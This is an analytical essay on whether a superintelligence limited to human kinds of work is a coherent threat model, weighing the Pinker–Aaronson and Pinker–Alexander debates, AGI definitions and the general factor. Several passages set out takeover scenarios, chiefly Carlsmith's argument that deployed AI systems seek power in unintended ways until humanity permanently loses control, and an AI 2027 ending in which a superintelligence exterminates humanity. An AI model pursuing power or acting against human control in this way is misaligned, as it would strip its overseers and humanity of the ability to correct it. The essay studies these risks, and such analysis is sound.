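# Superintelligence limited to the work humans already do: is it a coherent threat model?

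## What does the idea say, and what would make it coherent?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect whose abilities far exceed those of people. It is central to arguments that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Critics often reply that these arguments assume a machine with unlimited powers. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, has objected that they treat intelligence as a limitless power to solve any problem.

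Someone arguing that superintelligence is dangerous can assume only a machine far better than the best people at the kinds of work people already do (research, engineering, hacking, trading, persuading, organising). Such a machine would be a bounded-domain superintelligence. An unbounded superintelligence could solve practically any problem, limited at most by the laws of physics. Whether the bounded version makes sense, and whether it would be dangerous, depends first on how we define some terms that writers on AI use rather loosely.

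### Superintelligence and AGI

Most discussions start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In a passage quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), he tentatively defines superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". He leaves open how such an intellect works and whether it is conscious, because he is concerned with its causes and consequences. Elsewhere he says a superintelligence must far outperform today's best human minds in "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom himself concedes this wording is vague.

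The vagueness of "domains of interest" matters because it leaves the definition's scope open. The phrase could mean domains that interest humans, which would keep the definition close to what people do. It could also include the domains that *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) mentions, in which people could not even meaningfully take part. Neither interpretation requires unlimited power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, accepts this in *Superintelligent*, where he says that such a system would still be subject to physics and would not know everything. He warns against taking comfort from these limits, since a supernova's heat is also finite, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

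*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any current system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

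Speed and collective superintelligence fit the bounded idea easily, since both do work that people already do, but faster or with more workers. Quality superintelligence is harder to place. It fits if it only means doing human work better, since a physicist who makes fewer mistakes and has deeper insights is still doing physics. But the guide summarises it as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, and the modest assumption does not include that ability. Bostrom also thinks any of the three forms could eventually produce the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at.

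Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means something less ambitious, a machine about as capable as a person across most mental work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, dates the charter to 2018.) So one of the leading AI companies states its goal in terms of human work, with no mention of powers beyond it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, keeps much the same restriction in its definition of superintelligence. It requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains "of human interest and activity", and adds that such a system would be neither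 omniscient nor omnipotent.

The charter's definition still doesn't quite match the bounded idea. It sets no margin, so a system slightly better than people at just over half of paid work would qualify. It also measures work by its economic value, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object in *Position* that this may miss abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. A more serious problem for questions about catastrophe is that the definition omits fraud and sabotage, which some people do very well but few would call valuable work.

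### Breadth and height

The phrase "limited to human work" can suggest a limit on breadth, meaning which tasks a machine can do, or a limit on height, meaning how much better than people it does them. Bounded-domain superintelligence is limited only in breadth. A good deal of confusion comes from assuming that a machine limited to human tasks must also be only slightly better than us at them.

Morris and colleagues built a grid out of the two dimensions, which they call generality and performance. Performance rises from the level of an unskilled human, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman", which means better than everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman and narrow, and so is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from 2026, describes a rival scheme with five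 levels of generality, which it credits to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Because the grid measures performance against humans in percentiles, it cannot show how far a superhuman machine surpasses the best human.

Yudkowsky's scale goes a little higher. A weakly superhuman system beats all humans most of the time, a strongly superhuman one beats them by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs as well as possible. A task's ceiling is the best possible performance on it, and its headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has a low ceiling and no headroom, because a careful human already plays it optimally. Other tasks may have a great deal of headroom, and restricting a machine to human tasks does not reduce it.

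*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) has a diagram that shows twenty domains as spokes, with a circle marking human performance on each. A "savant", such as a pocket calculator, extends far outside the circle on a couple of spokes, while a superintelligence extends outside it on all but three. A bounded-domain superintelligence would extend far beyond the circle but add no new domains.

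Three hypothetical machines illustrate the difference. A chess engine beats every grandmaster and can do nothing else. A universal worker is three times as productive as the best expert in every existing occupation, and runs 50 times as fast. An unlimited problem-solver achieves any goal that anyone can state. The chess engine has great height but almost no breadth, and it threatens nobody. The problem-solver has no limit on either, and an argument that relies on it proves little, because the machine is by definition able to do harm.

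The universal worker is the interesting case because each of its skills is a human skill, but its productivity and speed multiply. It works through 50 hours of its own time in each of ours. If "three times as productive" means that it finishes three times as much work as an expert in each of those hours, a single copy does 150 expert-years of work in a year.

The 150-fold speedup applies only to work that consists of thinking. A project might take the best expert ten years, including one spent waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set. The nine years of thinking shrink to about 22 days, but the year of waiting stays the same, so the worker finishes in a year and three weeks, roughly nine times as fast as the expert. Genewein and colleagues count this among the basic limits on superintelligence, because experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough have to run in real time. But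 they also point out that operators can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned. A thousand universal workers would be a collective superintelligence as well as a speed one.

The worker's breadth is already strange by human standards. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to stop the development of such systems, similarly defines "full" AGI as performing at top expert level or better on essentially all human cognitive tasks. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he observes that no human has this type of intelligence, and that only large groups of top experts would have it if their abilities could be combined.

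### Two readings of "where humans already work"

"The work people already do" can mean two things. It can mean a fixed list of the tasks people perform today, which the machine does better. Or it can mean the kinds of activity people engage in, such as doing chemistry, arguing cases or writing software, whatever those activities produce. For much of the economy, both readings describe the same work. For example, a machine that is far better than people at payroll still produces payslips, but it produces correct ones sooner.

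The readings differ on open-ended work, where nobody decides in advance what the result will be. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent feats of AI, a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time under an outside force. If the limit is on kinds of activity, the proof falls within it, because humans have long proved theorems and the AI only did it better. If the limit is a fixed list of tasks, the answer depends on how someone worded the list. It would have included "work on the Navier–Stokes problem" but not "solve the Navier–Stokes problem", because nobody had solved it.

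A list of tasks therefore stays fixed only if its entries name products. An entry such as "do research" covers whatever the research turns up. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, pictures advanced AI as a wide range of services rather than a single agent, and one of those services is developing new services. Bostrom similarly argues, in a text published by Edge, that a superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than we are, and so could quickly develop all sorts of technologies that are possible in theory.

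Lists of tasks are also hard to test a machine against. Morris and colleagues think it impossible to name everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, and they ask for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, judge OpenAI's definition impossible to assess because the set of tasks never stops expanding. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that under every definition based on outperforming people, whoever claims to have reached the goal usually picks the tasks.

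Bounded-domain superintelligence makes sense only if "the work humans already do" means the kinds of activity humans already do. The list of worrying skills includes research and engineering, and a machine limited to today's products could not do research, because research has to produce results that people don't already have.

Under the bounded assumption, a superintelligence starts without skills that people lack. Morris and colleagues suggest some that a system at the top of their grid might have: decoding thoughts from brain signals, forecasting like an oracle, and talking with animals. A bounded system could still work towards these, because scientists already study brain signals and animal calls. But it would need experiments, equipment, money and people's cooperation, all of which take time and can go wrong, whereas an unbounded superintelligence is assumed to have such powers already.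 The limit therefore leaves room for the system to gain powers beyond it, possibly a lot of room, given that AI research is itself a human occupation.

### Threat models and four tests

A threat model, a term borrowed from computer security, is an account of who or what could cause a harm, with which abilities, why, and by which steps. Quinn and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, define it more loosely as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, divides the story in two in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. A development model explains how people come to build a powerful system, and a risk model explains how that system leads to an existential catastrophe. He adds that both models should use the same notion of the system. Otherwise it is easy to cheat by showing that companies are on course to build a very good worker, then describing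 the damage that a nearly omnipotent one could do.

At least one well-known argument for AI catastrophe does not require systems with unlimited abilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. The systems must also make plans and understand what power would do for them. His argument has six steps, all by 2070: (1) such systems become possible and affordable to build; (2) there are strong incentives to deploy them; (3) systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this grows until nearly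 all of humanity has permanently lost its power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's argument shows that the complaint about unlimited powers does not apply to every case for concern, but it does not show that the modest version succeeds. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of DeepMind's safety team, lists as a weakness that the argument has no development model, meaning an account of how the capable systems came about. A threat model must also cover more than ability. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) treats autonomy as separate from generality and intelligence, and a system can be general and highly intelligent while depending on people to direct it.

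For bounded-domain superintelligence to be a coherent threat model, it has to pass four tests:

1. Can anyone describe the system without contradiction?
2. Could people build it, with data, computing power and time that they could actually obtain?
3. Would its abilities suffice for catastrophe, without any help from abilities it does not have?
4. Would the limit last?

The tests are separate, and the consequences of failure depend on which test the idea fails. If the description contradicts itself, no such system can exist, so it poses no threat. Consistency alone shows little, since one can also describe a bridge across the Atlantic without contradiction. A system that people could build but that could not bring about a catastrophe might still do great harm, of the sort that societies have survived before. Failing the last test would not be reassuring. It would mean that a machine confined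 to human kinds of work soon turned itself, or its successors, into something that could do more, so the bounded threat model would describe only an early stage.

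## Can a machine far above human level be described without contradiction?

Pinker has long maintained that the concept of superintelligence makes no sense, and in June and July 2022 he debated this with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing. The debate began in emails among several academics and writers about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and whether bigger models of the same kind would stop making silly mistakes. Aaronson then published an essay by Pinker, his own answer and Pinker's reply in a blog post, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

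### Gadgets or general intelligence

Pinker thinks "general intelligence" has no useful meaning when applied to machines. In the essay he wrote for Aaronson, he complains that most definitions are either circular or mystical. The circular ones define it as being smarter than humans in every way without explaining "smarter", while the mystical ones treat it as a power to know everything and solve any problem. He prefers to define intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", where using information means performing computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities.

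On this definition, whether something counts as intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. A clever basketball strategy would be stupid if the team were trying to lose, and one that suits the professional rules may not suit the college rules. No physical system has complete information about the laws of its world, and its goals have to come from outside it. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, so engineers will build "better and better gadgets" but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

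Pinker's conclusion doesn't follow. Andrew Gauthier, commenting on Aaronson's post, objected that Pinker confuses a strategy with the system that produces strategies. A coach who moves from college to professional basketball can devise the new plays he needs with the same brain. Although a thousand environments may call for a thousand different strategies, a single learner might still find most of them. People are learners of this sort, up to a point, and Pinker's definition allows a machine to be a better one. His premises do rule out a machine that is good at everything without having to find anything out.

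Pinker also doubts that anyone would want an all-purpose machine, since he sees no reason why the best driving system should be any good at looking after children. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, another commenter, suggested a middle position, in which a "useful general intelligence" might be a system that could work as an above-average employee in 80 per cent of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely. He expected people to use it for specific tasks and not to give it control of everything.

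### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, and offers an example instead. Suppose a machine says whatever Albert Einstein would say in any situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Aaronson expects that, given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. These times are roughly Einstein's own divided by a thousand. He published special relativity in 1905 and completed general relativity in 1915, and a thousandth of one year is about nine hours, while a thousandth of ten years is less than four days. In one year, the machine would do as much thinking as Einstein at his peak would have done in a thousand.

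The machine could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. This assumes the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would think the same thoughts. Pinker can hardly object, since he defines intelligence in terms of computation himself. Nobody knows the detailed structure of Einstein's brain, but Aaronson considers this irrelevant to whether such a machine is possible. He imagines giving the simulated Einstein a comfortable simulated study and letting him talk to living physicists. Einstein could propose experiments to them, but he would find the wait excruciating, because a week-long experiment would seem to him to take about 19 years.

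Aaronson then adds simulations of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself. Each simulation runs a thousand times faster than the original and can work with thousands of sped-up copies of itself and the others. He thinks the simulations would quickly dominate intellectual life, leaving the original humans with little to do except understand their ideas and carry them out. He accepts that the simulations would have limited power over the physical world and would not pursue arbitrary goals.

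In Bostrom's terms, the fast Einstein is a speed superintelligence, and the crowd is also a collective one. The simulated people have no talents that real people lack. Einstein alone can do too little of the work humans do to be a bounded-domain superintelligence. The crowd comes closer, and adding enough engineers, hackers and negotiators would make it qualify.

Aaronson built the example this way to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. Einstein existed, so a mind with his talents is possible. If a computer can simulate that mind, Aaronson says, it can also do so a thousand times faster. He doesn't estimate the hardware this would require. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second and transistors can switch billions of times a second, which leaves room for a large speed-up, but simulating a single neuron takes a great many operations. If the computing power were unobtainable,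 nobody could build the machine, but its description would still not contradict itself.

### Does speed help?

Pinker replied that AI is not even heading towards a simulated Einstein. Einstein visualised physical situations and manipulated equations, whereas today's developers would train a neural network on billions of solved physics problems and hope that it absorbed the patterns. Aaronson had already said that he didn't expect AI to arrive by copying brains. How people try to build such a machine greatly affects whether they will succeed, but not whether the idea is consistent.

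Pinker's more technical objection is that searching through scientific theories a thousand times faster would make almost no difference, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. John Lawrence Aspden, a commenter, replied that the search would run a thousand times faster. Both are right. If we write each theory as a string of *n* binary digits, there are 2ⁿ possible strings, so each extra digit doubles the number to check. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so a machine that is a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten digits longer in the same time. If theories take 300 digits to write down, a machine that checks a billion a second needs about 10⁷⁴ years to check them all. The speed-up cuts this to about 10⁷¹ years, which is still far too long to be useful.

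Aaronson's example starts with a simulation that is just as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and then speeds it up. Whatever method Einstein used to get from special to general relativity, it took him about ten years, and the simulation needs a thousandth of that. Aaronson therefore calls it a "switcheroo" to object that Einstein didn't find relativity by checking every possible theory. Pinker is right that progress depends on the quality of the search as well as its speed, but the simulation searches as well as Einstein by definition.

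Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who took part in the emails, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 instead of Einstein. This scientist rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Running him a thousand times faster would presumably yield thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. Davis inferred that speed has little to do with genius, and that nobody can be confident how much more a sped-up Einstein would have achieved than the real one.

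Einstein's own career gives Davis some support. Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years looking for a unified field theory and never found one that worked. The speed-up would compress those years into eleven days, but it gives us no particular reason to think he would succeed with more time. Aaronson thinks it would be radical to claim that Einstein, given a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge, would achieve little more than he did. That seems reasonable, although nobody knows whether a mind can stay at its peak that long. But Davis accepts that the fast Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week. A machine that could do that would have been far ahead of every physicist alive, which is all the example has to show.

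Pinker is more convincing when he argues that science has to wait for experiments, as the universal worker did. He says, "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." If a fraction *w* of a project's time is spent waiting, faster thought can't make the whole project more than 1/*w* times faster. The worker's ten-year project included one year of waiting, so faster thought could make it at most ten times faster.

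How much waiting for evidence would slow a fast thinker depends on the field. Mateus Araújo, another of Aaronson's commenters, argued that special relativity rested on mechanics and electromagnetism that physicists already had by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have found it 43 years early. He speculated that the same thinker could also have worked out the necessary geometry without experiments, and so found general relativity 53 years early. This may be too generous, since experiments in the following decades helped persuade physicists that something was wrong with the old theory. But some of the evidence for general relativity was already available. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, and that Einstein's theory later did. They had to wait for an eclipse to test whether the sun bends starlight by the predicted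 amount, and got their measurements in 1919.

Pinker also observes that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". He was weak on quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he claimed that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States, then the only nuclear power, threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless it submitted to world government. A faster Einstein or Russell would only have given this advice sooner. This is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single ability that works equally well on everything, but it barely weakens the idea of a superintelligence limited to work humans already do. Joshua Zelinsky noted in the comments that Aaronson had anticipated the problem by listing several minds with different talents, and someone who wanted better political advice could simulate better politicians.

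The fast Einstein shows that we can describe, without contradiction, at least one system far above human level that uses only talents a human has had. Aaronson does not claim that it shows more. He says that whether anyone can build such a system is an engineering question to which nobody knows the answer, and he allows that someone could consistently think it lies thousands of years away and that AI has so far made no progress towards it. The example also does not show that the machine would be dangerous, because a simulated physicist could harm people only if he had some reason to and some way of affecting the world outside the simulation.

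### Superpowers and the meaning of "coherent"

In July, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* included a further statement by Pinker, who compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can define "superpower" as flight, enormous strength, X-ray vision and so on, and we would recognise Superman if we met him, but it doesn't follow that some advanced physiology provides all of these powers, or that athletes could get them by taking more steroids. Some machines fly and others see X-rays, but each relies on its own technology, and the word "superpower" doesn't help us understand any of them. Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is just as unhelpful for understanding AI.

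Aaronson answered that people from a few centuries ago would say we do have superpowers, such as the ability to summon any of several billion people onto a small screen. He suggested that we think of phones and aeroplanes as mere tools because we can still do so many things that they can't.

Aaronson and Pinker disagreed partly because they meant different things by "coherent". Aaronson calls an idea coherent if we could recognise the thing on seeing it. By that standard a perpetual-motion machine is coherent, even though it is physically impossible, but a square circle is not. Pinker had said that superintelligence was incoherent in the sense that it could not physically exist. When Aaronson pointed out that this was a different claim, Pinker replied that superintelligence, like superpowers, "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world".

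Pinker also found a flaw in the recognition standard. Someone could insist that they would recognise a square circle by its four equal perpendicular sides and by all its points being the same distance from the centre. Aaronson conceded that one could treat this as a coherent concept that logic prevents from ever applying to anything. It is therefore better to ask whether a description contradicts itself than whether we would recognise the thing described. By that test the fast Einstein is coherent, unlike the square circle. If the computational theory of mind is correct and the hardware is possible, the fast Einstein could also physically exist.

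Aaronson also offered a more ambitious standard, a mind that surpasses von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. This would be a quality superintelligence. The description isn't contradictory either, but no such mind has ever existed, so Aaronson can't point to an example to show that one is possible, as he did with Einstein. He relies instead on the claim that evolution left human brains well short of what physics allows.

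Even if Pinker is right that no single phenomenon corresponds to superintelligence, a bounded-domain superintelligence could consist of separate programs for chemistry, law, hacking and everything else, plus another program that assigns tasks to them, much like the collection of AI services that Drexler pictures. Enough of Pinker's gadgets would together amount to what he considers incoherent. Aaronson had made a similar point in June, when he granted for the sake of argument that every AI would have a fairly narrow goal, such as proving a particular theorem or making a hit romantic comedy. If machines could beat the world's best people at any such goal, he said, we would still face a situation that humans have never encountered.

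Whether the skills share a mechanism matters much more for how hard the system would be to build than for whether it is coherent. Pinker observed in 2022 that companies had spent enormous sums on self-driving cars without surpassing human drivers, even though driving has a simple goal and few controls. If every skill takes as much dedicated engineering, a machine that surpasses us at everything is a very long way off. He compared such a machine to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners forecast in the 1960s, which physics doesn't forbid but which would be very difficult to make and hardly worth the trouble. Aaronson replied with an imaginary 19th-century sceptic who sees no reason why one device should play music, order food and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right about how much work lay ahead but wrong to call the computer incoherent. Examples like these can be found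 for either side, so it is more useful to ask whether mental skills tend to occur together.

### The general factor

Sarah Constantin thought that Pinker's own views gave him a reason to take superintelligence seriously. According to Aaronson, she noted that Pinker has defended the existence of *g*, the general factor of human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists can summarise this pattern with a single number for each person. In the simplest model, a person's test score combines their *g*, weighted by how strongly the test reflects it, with a part specific to that test. This general factor accounts for a large share of the differences between people's scores and correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness. Constantin asked why we shouldn't extend the scale well past the highest human value, though not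 to infinity. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had discussed the same question in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

Pinker replied that *g* is useful for studying differences between people but completely irrelevant to AI. He compared it to the overall rating a consumer magazine gives a car. Cars with powerful engines often have better suspension and sound systems too, so an overall rating makes sense, but it doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could design a supervehicle by imagining a higher rating.

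He added that if superintelligence means an extremely high IQ, we have had it since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any human, and old-fashioned AI programs beat people at vocabulary tests and shape-sequence puzzles. None of these programs could drive a car or find a cure for cancer. This is a strong reply to Constantin. A person who can repeat twenty digits is probably good at reasoning too, but we can't infer the same about a program, because the correlation between those skills was found by testing people. To apply her argument to AI, we would need to know whether different skills are correlated in machines.

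### The letters of 2026

Pinker had not softened his view by 2023, when Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quoted him as saying that discussions of AI as a threat to human existence had lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast with two endings, in one of which a superintelligence exterminates humanity.

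In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned down the debate on 26 September because he considered such events a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He said that he and Alexander agreed on almost everything, but he still called most stories of AI doom "preposterous". His first argument, which he had also used against Aaronson, was that the people who tell these stories treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and finally to an omniscient superintelligence. He said that any real intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

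Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October with an argument that doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and the models to surpass people at some point. He accepts that one could quibble over the word and that progress will eventually level off. The argument doesn't require omniscience, so Pinker's reminder that machines must learn by observation doesn't count against it, since human scientists must too.

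Alexander's argument is better evidence of where AI is heading than of how far or how fast it will go. Williams (2026) draws this distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, where he says that each main claim made by people who expect superintelligence soon combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone could accept that models will pass human level and still doubt that they will pass it by much.

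Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 could fail at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid such blunders, and in 2023 he said of the models' ability, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." According to Alexander, GPT-4 could add two and one without difficulty, and an OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

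Pinker was clearly wrong about the blunders. But in 2022 he also told Aaronson's readers that a model without them would still not be approaching general intelligence, so the failed forecast doesn't refute his view of the concept. It does make his comparison with self-driving cars less persuasive, because he expected progress to come from engineering directed at each problem separately, and language models have picked up a wide range of skills from much the same training.

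Alexander returns to *g* to show that this is no accident. He writes that researchers have found something like it in rats, that Reader, Hager and Laland found it in primates, and that MacLean and colleagues extended something similar to birds. Later work, he says, compares animal species with one another. He suggests that general ability across species may depend on something as basic as the number of neurons. He also says that the AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without anyone trying to train the additional skills.

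The animal studies help answer Pinker's complaint that *g* describes only the narrow range of differences among humans, because species differ much more than people do. The study by MacLean and colleagues is weaker evidence about general intelligence than some of the others, because it measured only self-control, using two tasks. We also can't learn from animals what happens above the human level.

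Alexander's evidence from AI is more relevant, but comparing successive generations of models can mislead. If we compared phones made between 2010 and 2020, we would find that cameras, screens and processors all improved together, even though different engineers worked on each. Unlike phone features, however, AI skills have often improved when nobody was working on them. If a model gets better at forecasting when its developers only make it larger or train it on more text, forecasting and its other skills must have a common cause. The evidence would be more convincing still if skills also varied together among models released at the same time.

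The common cause may just be more data and computing power, in which case Pinker could still say that *g* is no more a mechanism than a car's overall rating is. But one project could produce many superhuman skills without a single mechanism of intelligence, if the same investment improves most of the skills at once and continues to do so above human level.

Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He begins with the extermination scene from *AI 2027* and objects to Alexander putting the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Alexander had conceded that live debates are bad for seeking truth, but neither man gave up his view of intelligence. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) awards Pinker a point for still calling intelligence a mechanism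 and not an elixir. Robbins also has Rand scold the two men for agreeing that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker has never denied that machines can surpass people at particular tasks, and Alexander's case doesn't depend on a machine that can do everything. Their main disagreement about the machine itself is whether its skills will keep improving together.

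## Better than which humans: alone, in organisations or equipped with AI?

Whether a machine is far better than the best people depends on whether we compare it with individual experts, whole organisations, or people who use AI themselves. Yudkowsky quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and the universal worker, which does 150 expert-years of thinking in a year, would easily meet it. But the worker's operators would need about 67 copies to match the thinking of a drug company with 10,000 scientists, and they would still lack the company's laboratories, money and licences.

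People equipped with AI are the most awkward comparison, because the AI they use could be the same system we are comparing them with.

### People and their tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI should be compared with people who use AI. They say human abilities have long depended on tools as well as biology. They regard AI as another tool, so they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Like Pinker, they reject a single scale of intelligence. They think AI's effects depend on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and that technology has greatly increased human power. They conclude that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

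They don't claim that AI will stop improving. They expect it to become far more advanced while people stay in charge of it and spend more and more of their working time controlling it. When Narayanan presented *AI as Normal Technology* at a World Bank conference, he divided the limits on human ability into computational limits, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. A machine that computes faster overcomes only the first sort directly, and Narayanan's thesis was that most tasks aren't like chess. (The essay predicts, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections.)

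*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers with a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The parody raises puzzles such as whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, whether a hot-air balloon has negative size, and whether a person standing on a train is larger than either the person or the train. These puzzles don't stop anyone from knowing that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. The group thinks intelligence is similar. Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even if there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

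The parody is a good reply to the complaint about scales, since we can often rank two things that are far apart without agreeing on a precise measure. It is less convincing about people equipped with AI, because a person who climbs onto a train always adds a little height, but a person who works with an AI may add a lot, add nothing, or make the result worse.

The AI Futures Project also denies that there is any fixed human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will probably lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, and better tools and methods keep raising the record, so it would be odd to assume that the current record is the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that this was their own point. They had never considered human ability biologically fixed, and better AI could raise performance on both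 sides of the comparison. Both groups expect the record to keep rising, but they disagree about whether people will still contribute to it.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, no machine can beat people who are allowed to use it, because they can always give it the task and copy out its answer. This is as true of a pocket calculator as of a machine that could run a war, so we can't use the comparison to tell which of them is dangerous. The comparison also assumes that the machine does what its users want. In a threat model, it may be pursuing its own aims or working for someone else. The people trying to stop it would then have only the AI tools that still worked for them, which might be weaker.

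Power is a better measure than intelligence for questions about catastrophe, and Carlsmith chose the abilities in his argument because they bring power. But people won't necessarily have more power than machines.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since shifted their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere near it, though they admitted in a footnote that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy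 to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks.

Someone who holds this position could accept that superintelligence is coherent and even possible, and still expect hospitals and courts to take years to make good use of it. The position is less reassuring about a hostile machine, which wouldn't have to wait for institutions to approve its plans.

### Errors that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard in *Superintelligent*, his article for the online encyclopaedia Arbital. He says a superintelligence should be "efficient" relative to every human and every human group, in both its estimates and its plans.

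An efficient estimate may be wrong, but nobody can tell in which direction. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but a person couldn't say that its estimate will be 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the estimate would already account for that. If *X* is the true value, *m* is the machine's estimate and *I* is everything that some group of people knows, including *m*, then the estimate is efficient relative to that group when E[*X* − *m* | *I*] = 0, meaning that the expected error given what the group knows is zero. Yudkowsky compares this to the stock market, where nobody without private information can foresee that Microsoft's shares will rise by 20 per cent in six months.

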